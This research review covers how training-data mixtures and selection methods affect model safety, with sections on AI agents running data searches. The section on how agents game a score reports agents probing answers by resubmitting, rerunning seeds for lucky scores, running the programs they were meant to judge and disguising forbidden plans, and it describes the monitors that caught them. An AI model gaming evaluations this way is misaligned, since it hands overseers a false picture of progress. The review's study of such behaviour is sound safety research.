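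This doesn't contradict the results of Tice and colleagues, who ran no such tests because their models were too weak. OpenAI's different post-training could also explain some of the gap, and OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result at Anthropic. They trained on documents about the constitution that describes how the company wants its model to behave. This improved behavior in agent tests unlike the training data, and the effect could survive reinforcement learning.

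The best public data on dose come from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a shipping office where an AI assigns crews to trading runs, either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest cost. Models first trained on documents about an AI that follows the charter, then on 8,192 examples where both motives lead to the same choice. The test used cases where the motives conflict. The table gives the percentage of choices that followed the charter, with the result for a control model trained on unrelated text in parentheses:

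| Tokens about the charter | 4 billion parameters | 12 billion | 27 billion | 110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11 (12) | 18 (21) | | |
| 5 million | 11 (10) | 39 (29) | 48 (40) | |
| 19 million | | 49 (18) | 46 (32) | |
| 50 million | 12 (9) | 65 (22) | 62 (26) | |
| 190 million | | | 75 (43) | 90 (37) |
| 1 billion | | | | 89 |

Each cell is a single training run, and the controls for the 27-billion-parameter model range from 26 to 43, so small differences mean little. Still, the amount of added data has a clear effect on the 12-billion-parameter model and no effect on the smallest. For the largest model, the effect seems to have leveled off by 190 million tokens.

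A small change in post-training nearly flattened this curve. When 164 of the 8,192 post-training examples (2 percent) favored the cheaper crew, the 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter 9 percent of the time at the 50-million-token dose, down from 65 percent. In the largest model, increasing the pretraining text about the charter from 190 million tokens to a billion raised the rate only from 13 to 17 percent.

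The content of the documents mattered about as much as a tenfold change in the number of tokens. The 12-billion-parameter model showed a rate of 37 percent with 50 million tokens of documents that lacked worked examples of the charter in use, about the same as with 5 million tokens of the usual documents. A developer should probably put descriptions of good behavior and demonstrations of it in separate domains.

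Baines and colleagues also found that the contrary examples greatly changed how the largest model acted but hardly changed how often it described and endorsed the charter. This resembles the gap between results on OpenAI's multiple-choice questions and its agent tests. An optimizer that targeted only questions about AI conduct could find a mixture that improves a model's answers without improving its behavior.

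### When the model sees the data

A mixture specifies how much of each domain a model sees, but not when. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that classifiers had scored for harmfulness. They turned each model into an assistant, with some training on refusals, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary math problems, which tends to wear refusals away. They measured how many harmful requests each model then answered:

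| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on why such requests are harmful | 23.0% |

Before the math fine-tuning, the models trained on the first and last of these mixtures answered only 1.6 and 0.7 percent of the requests, respectively, so a test at that point would barely have distinguished them. Maini and colleagues tested only one amount of each kind of text, so the table doesn't show whether more or less would have been better. They also inserted a warning marker into harmful passages at 3, 5 and 10 percent of the positions in the text, and 5 percent worked best. A decoding method that avoids continuations likely to produce the marker lowered the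 final rate to 8.3 percent.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same data and model size but began with only safe text. They introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start of the 600-billion-token run, after 20 or 60 percent of it, or never. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20 or 60 percent gave the safest pretrained and instruction-tuned models, and 20 percent was best after fine-tuning on math. With the marker-based decoding method, starting at the beginning was best in all three tests, but the later starts protected better against an automated jailbreak.

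A later start also means less added data, since the model that started at 60 percent of training saw it for only the remaining 40 percent. Sam and colleagues conclude that timing matters as well as quantity, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount. But the same pattern would appear if a middle amount worked best, as with toxic text. Telling the two explanations apart would require models that see the same total amount at different times.

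The late-stage runs of Tice and colleagues come closer to that. They used about the same 500 million tokens of aligned documents, either spread across mid-training or concentrated in the last billion tokens, and the misalignment rates after post-training were 24.2 and 15.2 percent, respectively. An ordinary mixing law would receive nearly identical inputs for these two models and predict nearly identical scores.

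Dividing training into phases and giving the domain a separate share in each would fix this. With three phases, splitting one domain this way would add two coefficients to an exponential law, which would require six more proxies by the rule in *Olmix*. Splitting all 24 domains would take 213 proxies. These counts assume that the effects of the phases add up in the exponent, which the reversals after post-training make doubtful.

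### Which curves a swarm could fit

The exponential law cannot describe the toxicity results, because its predicted score can only rise or only fall as a developer replaces clean text with toxic text. If the law were fitted to the DPO results, the mixture with the best predicted score would contain as much 4chan text as the cap allowed. *Olmix* can find an intermediate amount of a data source when adding more improves one task's score and worsens another's, but not when a single score is best at an intermediate amount.

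Adding the square of the toxic share to the formula would fix this with one more coefficient, and the problem would stay convex as long as the curve is U-shaped and the developer sets a ceiling on toxicity. With the parabola for Toxigen after DPO, a toxicity ceiling of 30 allows any share between about 7.5 and 21 percent. If general loss rises with the toxic share, the best share would be near the lower end. The curve comes from 1-billion-parameter models that each took at most 192 GPU-hours to pretrain, so a modest swarm at that size is realistic.

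Mixture optimization looks harder to apply to the charter results. The curve for the 12-billion-parameter model rises steadily and a simple formula could fit it, but a swarm of much smaller proxies might show no effect at any dose, as happened with rare facts. Any fit would also hold for only one post-training recipe, so a developer would have to choose the recipe first, or post-train each proxy with several versions of it and use the worst score.

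Too few doses of text about aligned AI have been tested to fit a curve. Two points, such as 45 percent with no added text and 9 percent with 1 percent added, are consistent with a straight line, an early plateau or a sudden jump. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) offers weak evidence of a plateau for a related kind of data. It compared one pass over 219 million tokens of safety text at the end of pretraining with repeating the same text up to 500 million tokens. After post-training, the single pass reduced lost refusals by 71 to 103 percent as much as the larger dose did, depending on the benchmark. Adding new documents could have a different effect from repeating old ones.

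Researchers often set the dose by how much data they have available. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added written reflections to about 10 percent of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. That 10 percent consisted of every document its classifier scored as harmful, plus a random sample of harmless ones with the same number of tokens. The labels were also unreliable. A check of 975 documents the classifier had rated as severe found that only 2.7 percent were severe and 61 percent were harmless. A domain built from such labels would contain much less harmful text than its share of the mixture suggests.

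Measuring how behavior changes with the amount of text added late in pretraining would take relatively little compute. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 GPU-hours for each complete model. Based on token counts, an extra billion tokens of pretraining followed by their post-training would take roughly 200 GPU-hours. Testing six amounts with three runs each would then take about 3,600 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the compute for one complete model. The runs should keep the total number of tokens fixed and include agent tests as well as questions, if the model is capable enough to take agent tests. Doing the same for text added throughout pretraining would require 18 complete models, or about $630,000 at the study's estimate of $35,000 each.

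## Fine-tuning experiments that optimized data for safety

Automatic methods have chosen training data by its effect on safety, but only in fine-tuning, where a complete run can take a few hours. These methods address weakened refusals rather than hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning an assistant for a new task tends to weaken its refusals, even when the new data are harmless. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant on math problems, and the model's rate of harmful answers to one set of jailbreak prompts rose from 10.5 to 22.9 percent. An optimizer can try to prevent this by dropping the examples that weaken refusals or by adding the right amount of safety data.

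### Bilevel selection

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, gave every fine-tuning example its own weight and learned the weights by solving two nested problems. The inner problem trains the model on the weighted examples. The outer problem looks for the weights whose trained model has the lowest loss on a separate set of safe examples:

minimize *L*_safe(*θ*(*w*)) over *w*, where *θ*(*w*) minimizes Σ *w_i* *ℓ_i*(*θ*)

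Here *w_i* is the weight of example *i* and *ℓ_i* is the model's loss on it. This problem has the same two-level structure as the search for a pretraining mixture, but it weights single examples instead of domains.

SEAL trains two copies of the model side by side, because an exact solution would require a new training run for every change in the weights. The task copy learns only from the weighted fine-tuning examples, while the safety copy learns from those and the safe examples. If the safety copy predicts an example worse than the task copy, that example probably conflicts with the safe data, and the algorithm lowers its weight. For example, if a harmful answer had a loss of 2.0 in the safety copy and 0.8 in the task copy, the gap of 1.2 would lower its weight. A difficult but harmless proof with a loss of 2.0 in both copies would keep its weight.

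To save memory, the main experiments dropped the task copy and assumed that its loss could get close to zero on every example. Under that assumption, the proof and the harmful answer look equally bad, because the safety copy has a loss of 2.0 on both.

Even so, the method worked when much of the data was harmful. Shen and colleagues mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, then fine-tuned Llama 3 on the top-ranked 80 percent. GPT-4 compared the model's answers to harmful requests with those of a model trained on the full set. The model trained on selected data won 69 percent of the time, against 56 percent for one trained on a random 80 percent. The 80 percent cutoff suited this data unusually well because about 80 percent of it was ordinary instructions, but safety also held up at lower cutoffs.

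Results for another 7-billion-parameter model were less favorable to learned selection. When the researchers kept only 20 percent of the data, learned selection raised the win rate on safety tests by about 14 points over training on all of it, and random selection raised it by 15, apparently because training on less data does less damage in itself. When they kept 80 percent, learned selection gained 16 to 19 points and random selection only 5, so the selector is most useful to a developer who wants to keep most of the data. On a pool with no deliberately harmful examples, Shen and colleagues found only a slight advantage.

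### A medical version with more even weights

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, found that on the original test data, SEAL gave 42 percent of the total weight to 5 percent of the examples. Most of the others had weights so close to zero that their order means little, but keeping 80 percent of the pool requires a cutoff among them.

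Their remedy is to add a penalty to the outer problem:

*λ* Σ *q_i* ln *q_i*

where *q_i* is example *i*'s share of the total weight. The penalty is lowest when all the shares are equal. Apart from a constant, it is the KL penalty in *Olmix*, because equal weights on all examples give every domain its natural share. With *λ* = 1, the share of weight on the top 5 percent of examples fell from 42 to 13 percent.

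Shi and colleagues tested the method on answers to patients' questions from an online health service. The candidate pool had 20,000 answers that a language model had rewritten to be safer and 5,000 dangerous original answers. Another 25,000 rewritten answers, which clinicians had checked, served as the safe examples. After fine-tuning on the 80 percent of the pool that the method selected, Llama 3.1 answered safely 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 64.7 percent with SEAL, 62.9 percent with random selection and 57.3 percent with the whole pool. The order was the same for Qwen3, and neither model scored worse on a test of medical skill than the version trained with SEAL.

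The improvement over SEAL is plausible but uncertain. Each figure comes from one run on 466 questions, so its standard error is about two points. On Llama 3.1, random selection beat the whole pool by 5.6 points, although both contain roughly the same proportion of dangerous answers. Luck or slightly shorter training can therefore produce a gap of that size, which is larger than the gap between the two selectors.

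The researchers also varied the mixture by hand. They combined the checked and selected answers into one safety domain, used 50,000 unscreened answers as the other domain, and kept the number of training steps fixed:

| Share of safety data | Llama 3.1: medical skill | Llama 3.1: safe answers | Qwen3: medical skill | Qwen3: safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.9 | 38.0% | 33.5 | 69.7% |
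| 25% | 20.5 | 42.7% | 33.9 | 71.9% |
| 50% | 21.3 | 55.6% | 34.2 | 78.5% |
| 75% | 20.1 | 64.2% | 33.2 | 82.6% |
| 100% | 19.8 | 74.7% | 33.0 | 86.3% |

Medical skill peaks at an even split between the two domains, but the differences are small. For a developer who would accept half a point less skill than with no safety data, the best mixture is safety data alone. This is an easy case for an optimizer because both domains consist of medical answers, so replacing one with the other hardly reduces what the model learns about medicine. Removing dangerous biology data could reduce what a model learns about neighboring subjects much more.

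### Weighting tasks by their distance from a specialist

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, weighted whole datasets, which is closer to mixing domains. They worked with DPO, the training on pairs of better and worse answers. Their method first trains a specialist model on each dataset and records its loss on every example. It then trains one generalist on all the datasets, and for each task it computes the average over examples of

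max(generalist's loss − specialist's loss, 0)

The procedure gives more weight to the task with the largest average, much as DoReMi does with domains. DoReMi measures every domain against one reference model and discards the model it trains this way. Here, each task has its own specialist, and the generalist is the final model. The procedure takes about twice the compute of ordinary DPO.

Once the generalist matches the safety specialist on every safety example, the gap is zero and those examples stop influencing training. In this respect the gap works like a hazard floor. For hazardous knowledge, a model trained without the dangerous text would take the specialist's place.

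In one experiment, Corrado and colleagues combined a helpfulness dataset with a harmlessness dataset to train a 7-billion-parameter model. They scored Toxigen in the opposite direction from the toxicity results in the previous section, so 100 means that none of the output was toxic:

| Training data | Instruction following (IFEval) | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | Non-toxic output (Toxigen) |
|---|---|---|---|
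| None (starting model) | 35.3 | 8.6 | 51.6 |
| Helpfulness only | 42.5 | 17.6 | 36.1 |
| Harmlessness only | 29.0 | 6.7 | 100.0 |
| Both, pooled | 41.2 | 6.9 | 99.99 |
| Both, sampled equally | 44.2 | 15.5 | 99.93 |
| Both, with adaptive sampling | 44.6 | 16.9 | 99.99 |

Pooling the datasets, the standard practice, gave an almost perfect toxicity score on Toxigen but a chat score below the starting model's. All three ways of combining the data, including adaptive sampling, scored near the maximum on Toxigen, so that score alone can't help an optimizer choose among them.

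Adaptive sampling barely beat equal sampling here. Its advantage was clearer when Corrado and colleagues combined helpfulness, harmlessness and coding. Equal sampling then did worse than pooling, scoring 38 percent on one coding test while pooling scored 55 percent. Both adaptive versions had higher averages than equal sampling and pooling. A simple rule that works for one set of tasks can apparently fail when a developer adds another task.

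The number of tasks matters too. The researchers used one harmlessness dataset and ten copies of a small coding dataset, and treated each copy as a separate task. One version of their method always samples tasks equally and adapts only their weights in the loss, so it drew one example in 11 from the harmlessness data. At most 90 percent of the trained model's output was non-toxic. With the version that adapts how often each task is sampled, that share quickly reached almost 100 percent.

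### How much safety data, and which examples

*GR-SAP* adds safety examples that the model generates itself. The model writes risky requests and answers them, a classifier flags the unsafe answers, and a rewriting step replaces those with safe ones. When these examples made up 10 percent of the fine-tuning data, Llama 3's average rate of harmful answers was 0.6 percent, compared with 6.3 percent without them.

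Fang and colleagues varied the share of safety data from 0 to 30 percent and found U-shaped curves in most cases, so more safety data was not always better. When Llama 3 was fine-tuned on grade-school math, it gave harmful answers to 0.9 percent of the jailbreak prompts with a 10 percent share and 8.1 percent with a 30 percent share. Their theory does not predict this increase. It bounds the loss of safety by a sum in which only one term depends on the share *r*. That term is proportional to (1 − *r*)/*r*, so it falls by about three quarters between 10 and 30 percent.

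They suggest that too much added data introduces noise. The most useful examples may also have run out. Rewritten answers made up less than a tenth of the generated data but accounted for most of the safety improvement, since leaving them out raised the average harmful rate from 0.6 to 5.0 percent. A larger safety share might have contained proportionally fewer of them, in which case increasing the domain's weight also changed its content.

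Which examples a developer adds can matter more than how many. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, kept safety data at one example per 100 task examples and changed only how they chose it. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer from Llama 3, averaged over seven fine-tuning tasks:

| Choice of safety examples | From the Aegis dataset | From the BeaverTails dataset |
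|---|---|---|
| None added | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random | 7.5% | 59.2% |
| Longest answers | 53.7% | 50.2% |
| DataRx | 4.3% | 13.7% |

With Aegis, the result ranged from 4 to 54 percent at the same domain weight, depending on which examples were selected. A mixer that adjusted only the weights could not have found the better selection. Adding a safety dataset can also make a model less safe. Random examples from BeaverTails made the model much less safe than no safety data did, and Fang and colleagues saw the same thing.

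DataRx selects requests that the model currently gets wrong. It averages the model's internal activations over 100 refusals and, separately, over 100 harmful answers. It then scores an answer by how much closer its activations are to the refusal average than to the harmful average. It prioritizes examples whose reference answer scores much higher than the model's own answer to the same request. DataRx considers only harmful requests paired with refusals, so part of its advantage over random selection comes from ordinary filtering.

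When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of safety data, safer models generally refused more harmless questions. Adding more data from Aegis sometimes made the model less safe. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts, so an optimizer needs a separate limit on needless refusals. Fang and colleagues measured harmful answers and task accuracy but not needless refusals, so their preferred share of 10 percent may be too high or too low once those are counted.

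As with toxic text in pretraining, a swarm would also need a formula that allows a minimum at an intermediate share.

### Estimating the effect of each example

Data attribution is a finer alternative to domain weights. It estimates how much each training example affects a chosen result, such as the loss on a set of unsafe answers. Influence functions, used in the toxicity study described at the start of this report, are one kind. A simpler kind compares gradients. If *g_i* is the gradient of the loss on training example *i* and *g_r* is the gradient on a reference answer, one small training step on the example changes the reference loss by about

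−*η* (*g_i* · *g_r*)

where *η* is the learning rate. For a model with two parameters, suppose *g_r* = (1, −1) and *η* = 0.1. An example with gradient (2, 1) lowers the reference loss by about 0.1, and one with gradient (−1, 1) raises it by 0.2. If the reference answer is unsafe, the developer would want to drop the first example.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether data attribution methods could find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations. The methods did substantially worse when the ordinary data included refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behavior. In some applications, simple classifiers matched or beat attribution. Dangerous and ordinary virology resemble each other in much the same way, so gradient similarity alone might flag both.

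Another weakness of comparing gradients is that it covers only one training step, while an example's effect depends on everything the model learns afterward. A metagradient accounts for this because it is the derivative of the finished model's score with respect to each example's weight, calculated backward through the whole training run.

Computing metagradients used to require storing the model's state at every training step. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) save only a few states and recreate the rest by repeating parts of the run. For 1,000 steps, their method can work with roughly 30 saved states and the compute of four training runs. But ordinary training often gives infinite or useless metagradients, so they first had to modify the training procedure to make its results change more smoothly with the data.

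Engstrom and colleagues then selected data by repeatedly adding copies of examples expected to help and removing copies of those expected to hurt. A 2-billion-parameter model retrained on the selected instructions scored 42.5 percent on MMLU, compared with 41.2 percent when trained on all the data and 41.8 percent when trained on data selected by an attribution method. They also saw signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising when an optimizer adjusts about 270,000 copy counts using only a handful of target questions. Optimizing against a small set of weapons questions would carry a similar risk.

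*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) used metagradients to learn continuous weights for the training data of reward models. It optimized for accuracy on science, mathematics and coding, not safety. After retraining with these weights, the model's loss on new examples was 0.578, about 15 percent lower than without weighting. The best attribution method had a loss of 0.619. When attribution methods kept only a small fraction of the data, they tended to favor examples in which people preferred the longer answer, which may have taught the models to judge answers by length.

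The method also reduced the weight of data from suspected bots. It can optimize data weights for any differentiable target, even one that would make a poor training loss. Driss and colleagues wanted a reward model that ranks language models correctly. With ordinary training, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.54 with the true ranking. Training directly on a smooth measure of the ranking lowered the correlation to 0.33, while ordinary training with data weights chosen to improve the ranking raised it to 0.63. A safety test might likewise work better as a target for choosing data than as a training loss.

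### What would change in pretraining

About 100 examples can restore refusals because the model has already learned to refuse. Removing knowledge would require SEAL's outer problem to raise the loss on dangerous answers to a hazard floor.

SEAL saves memory by assuming a loss near zero instead of keeping a second model, but this shortcut would also fail in pretraining. The assumption may be reasonable for a small fine-tuning set, which a model can nearly memorize. In pretraining, the model sees most text only once or a few times, and much of it is inherently unpredictable. Without the second model, the algorithm would lower the weight of any text that is hard to predict. A pretraining version would have to keep the second model, just as DoReMi needs its reference model.

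Learning a separate weight for every example is practical for a pool of 25,000 answers, but not for the hundreds of millions of documents in a pretraining corpus. Driss and colleagues instead learned a rule with 4,609 coefficients that turns a numerical summary of a text's content into a weight. The rule worked on new examples, and weights learned with a 500-million-parameter model improved models of up to 7 billion parameters. A developer could try to learn such a rule for a hazard score and use it instead of a classifier to sort documents into bands for a mixer.

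That transfer may be misleading for rare facts, because the small model was already pretrained and could do the task reasonably well. If a small proxy has learned none of the dangerous facts, its metagradients can only identify documents that teach the vocabulary and style of the answers.

Fine-tuning avoids this difficulty because a developer can test data mixtures on the full-size model instead of extrapolating from small proxies. One complete run of the medical method took Shi and colleagues 7.3 GPU-hours with Llama 3.1, so 75 runs would take only about 550 GPU-hours.

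Pretraining studies should also include a comparison with random selection. A study that reduces the weight of suspicious biology papers should also train a model with the same number of biology tokens removed at random. Otherwise, researchers could credit the optimizer's choice of papers for a lower hazard score that came from training on less biology.

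## Experiments with AI agents that run the search

The optimizers described so far choose weights, but people still define the domains, pick the tests and decide what to try next. An AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code over many steps, could do that work too by proposing domains, training on a mixture, checking the scores and revising. In 2026 several groups had agents run this loop to improve capability, and Anthropic had them run a similar one to improve safety. The agents did well at both, but the safety results came from short fine-tuning runs meant to change behavior. No published trial seems to have used an agent to reduce hazardous knowledge in pretraining.

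### Searching for capability

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, introduced a benchmark called Curation-Bench. Its main task is to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The agent can inspect the pool and write any selection program it likes, but it can't change the training code or the eight tests that supply the score. Each session allows ten attempts, and the best one counts. The agents' scores here are averages over three sessions:

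| Training examples | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 at random, best of ten draws | 32.5 |
| 10,000 chosen by two published methods | 33.2 and 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by four different agents | 32.8 to 33.7 |
| All 665,000 | 37.1 |

The agents matched the published methods, but mostly by adjusting how many examples came from each source. In one typical session, only two of the ten attempts tried a new kind of policy. The last two improvements raised the score from 33.63 to 33.70 and then to 33.74. These gains could easily be noise, because random draws differ by about 0.3. A swarm and a fitted formula already do this kind of tuning more systematically, so an agent adds more when it tries something the formula can't cover.

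When Kang and colleagues required the agent to adapt a published method at every attempt, the share of attempts with a new kind of policy rose from 27 to 67 percent. The best session reached 34.9, above what either published method achieved with ten times as much data, but the improvement wasn't reliable, since the lowest of the three sessions reached only 32.6. The winning program kept examples on which the model had a high loss, then dropped those with the very highest loss as probable noise. A different protocol, which made the agent cite evidence for every change, lowered the average to 32.9.

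Agents can also write rules for selecting individual documents, which would avoid the coarseness of domain weights. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs that select pretraining text by features such as length, variety of wording, predictability and topic. Each program's score came from four 125-million-parameter proxy models, each trained for ten minutes. After 200 attempts, the best program gave 0.9475 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 0.9484 for random documents and 0.9550 for a mixture chosen by RegMix. RegMix may have done worse than random selection because the corpus was already an optimized mixture and the test text came from the same corpus.

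The agent's small advantage disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters, where its program scored 0.7065 and random selection scored 0.7055. A developer could add a hazard classifier's output to the list of features, and the agent might find better rules than a single threshold. But the agent would still need a hazard score that changes measurably in a 125-million-parameter model.

### Hugging Face's mixture search

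The largest of these trials used a model big enough to produce meaningful benchmark scores. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, gave an agent built on Claude Opus 5 a budget of 11,000 GPU-hours to find a mixture for a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model. The agent trained 19 models on different mixtures, each for about 38 hours on eight GPUs. Its best mixture averaged 62.8 percent over ten benchmarks, compared with 58.8 percent for the best mixture the company had found in more than 200,000 GPU-hours of its own experiments.

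The search and the final comparison used the same ten benchmarks, so some of the four-point gain may come from overfitting to them. The agent saw all ten scores after every run, chose which checkpoint's scores to count for each model, and changed its formula for the overall score several times. The best of the 19 mixtures under its final formula is different from the best under Hugging Face's plain average.

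The agent also read all 2,114 questions in one part of a benchmark and concluded that 83.5 percent of them tested recognition of people, places, artworks or text. It then designed a mixture that cut the share of general questions about images from 22 to 12 percent. An agent given the questions in a hazard test might likewise tailor the mixture to them, removing text on the tested facts while leaving equally dangerous text on untested ones.

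Letting the agent look also had a benefit. For three days it tried to fix a weakness in science questions that turned out to be a grading error. The grader marked "B" as correct but rejected "B" followed by a blank line and an explanation. One mixture scored 64.6 percent against the baseline's 69.2 under the faulty grader, and 77.6 against 76.0 after the correction. Fitting a formula to the faulty scores would have led the search away from a better mixture. For a hazard test, a developer could have a separate agent inspect the questions and grading, and show only the scores to the agent that chooses the data.

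### Searching for safer behavior

Anthropic's first trial, in April 2026, concerned a problem in safety research called weak-to-strong supervision. A small model labels the training data, and the aim is to train a larger model that does better than its teacher. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score after training on correct labels − teacher's score)

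If the teacher scores 60, training on correct labels gives 80 and a new method gives 75, the method recovers 0.75 of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand and scored 0.23. Nine Claude agents working in parallel then scored 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. One of the agents' methods scored 0.75 purely by selecting data. It kept the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the way the larger model grouped the data.

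The methods transferred unevenly. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another worked only on mathematics. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they extracted the model's preferences poorly, but they also warn that agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they search on.

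The second trial, in August, is closer to a search for safer training data. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to two days. In each attempt, an agent fine-tuned an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents could change the data, the training method or both.

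The score combined three to five benchmarks and fell to zero if any of them failed to improve. The winning methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, with the lowest share for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the original model on that benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the result did not generalize.

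Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven failures they addressed, the agents found a better idea than the researchers did, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is therefore stronger evidence that agents can test many ideas quickly than that they have better ideas.

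The study also rejected methods that damaged general capability, much as a mixture optimizer would limit general loss, but its limit was loose. The study used 200 to 300 questions from each of three tests and rejected a model only if the 95 percent confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's interval. A drop of up to 11 to 13 points could therefore pass. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. To catch a two-point drop by the same rule, a test would need about 9,600 questions for a model that gets half of them right. None of the three tests measured neighboring knowledge separately.

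In another experiment, the agent could change only the training data. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating data to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. As in Hugging Face's trial, the same test guided the search and produced the final scores. The experiment tested behavior that a little fine-tuning can change, so it provides little evidence about how easily an agent could remove knowledge.

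### How agents game a score

Agents also look for ways to raise a score without solving the problem. In the April trial, they could submit predictions as often as they liked. To find the right answer to a question with two options, an agent submitted its predictions twice, changing only that answer, and checked which version scored higher. Agents also retrained with many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score highest. On coding problems, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of search.

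The August trial blocked the answer trick by accepting only trained models and never showing agents the test questions. One monitor reviewed the code before each run, and another looked for cheating afterward and confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a better score, and one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

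Luck would be a particular problem for a hazard score. If retraining on the same mixture typically moved the score by 1.3 points, the lowest of ten retrainings would be about two points below the average. For comparison, Anthropic's pretraining filter lowered accuracy on dangerous questions by only 2.9 points. A developer should therefore retrain the finalists with new seeds and average all the results.

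### Why the safety trials used fine-tuning

The trials differ widely in how long an agent waits for a score and in what checks that score afterward:

| Trial | Goal | One attempt | Check outside the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting image–caption pairs for pretraining | Capability | 4 hours on one GPU, half of it testing | None |
| Selecting web text for pretraining | Capability | 10 minutes on four GPUs | Larger models and a second score |
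| Mixing vision-language data | Capability | 38 hours on eight GPUs | None |
| Weak-to-strong supervision, April | Safety | Under 2 hours of fine-tuning | Other datasets and a production model |
| Ten alignment failures, August | Safety | 30 minutes on one GPU | Hidden benchmarks, larger models and new conversations |

The safety trials had faster feedback than Hugging Face's and better final checks than most of the capability trials. These differences have more to do with the stage of training than with the goal. A finished assistant already has the abilities that fine-tuning redirects, so half an hour of fine-tuning can change how often it deceives or gives in to a jailbreak. But finding out what a model knows when certain papers are left out of its training data requires pretraining it without them.

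The August study also illustrates why small proxies are no substitute. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the original model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, because a score near zero may mean that the model lacks the ability being tested. Small proxies fail a similar requirement on dangerous questions because they do no better than guessing. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that tiny proxies are often inaccurate even for mathematics and code, because they train too little to learn those skills.

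*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says experiments on pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. Chen and colleagues worry that slow feedback could make alignment research progress more slowly than capability research. Hazardous knowledge seems to be a clear example, since an agent can improve general loss in ten-minute runs but needs much larger runs to detect the hazard.

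### What a pretraining version would cost

Suppose an agent plans the swarm of 102 mixtures described earlier, with the three riskiest web topics split into bands. At $2 per GPU-hour, with the training times given earlier for other studies, the swarm would cost:

| Models in the swarm | GPU-hours per mixture | GPU-hours for 102 mixtures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 0.2 | 20 | $40 |
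| 125 million, four copies per mixture | 0.67 | 68 | $140 |
| 4 billion | 1,700 | 173,000 | $350,000 |
| 6.9 billion | 15,600 | 1.6 million | $3.2 million |

The last row uses the size of EleutherAI's models, for which there is direct evidence that filtering can reduce dangerous knowledge. That swarm would take about 1.5 times the compute used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. All 1,601 attempts in the August trial together took about 800 GPU-hours of training, or 5 percent of the amount used to train one EleutherAI model.

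An agent's low cost matters much less in pretraining, where the training runs are the main expense. In the August trial, an agent cost about $4 per hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 per hour. Five agents working for two days would cost $960, and 160 half-hour training runs would cost $160 at the same GPU price. Hugging Face's 19 completed pretraining runs would cost about $11,600 at that price, while a $100 subscription was enough for the agent. A good pretraining agent would therefore need few attempts.

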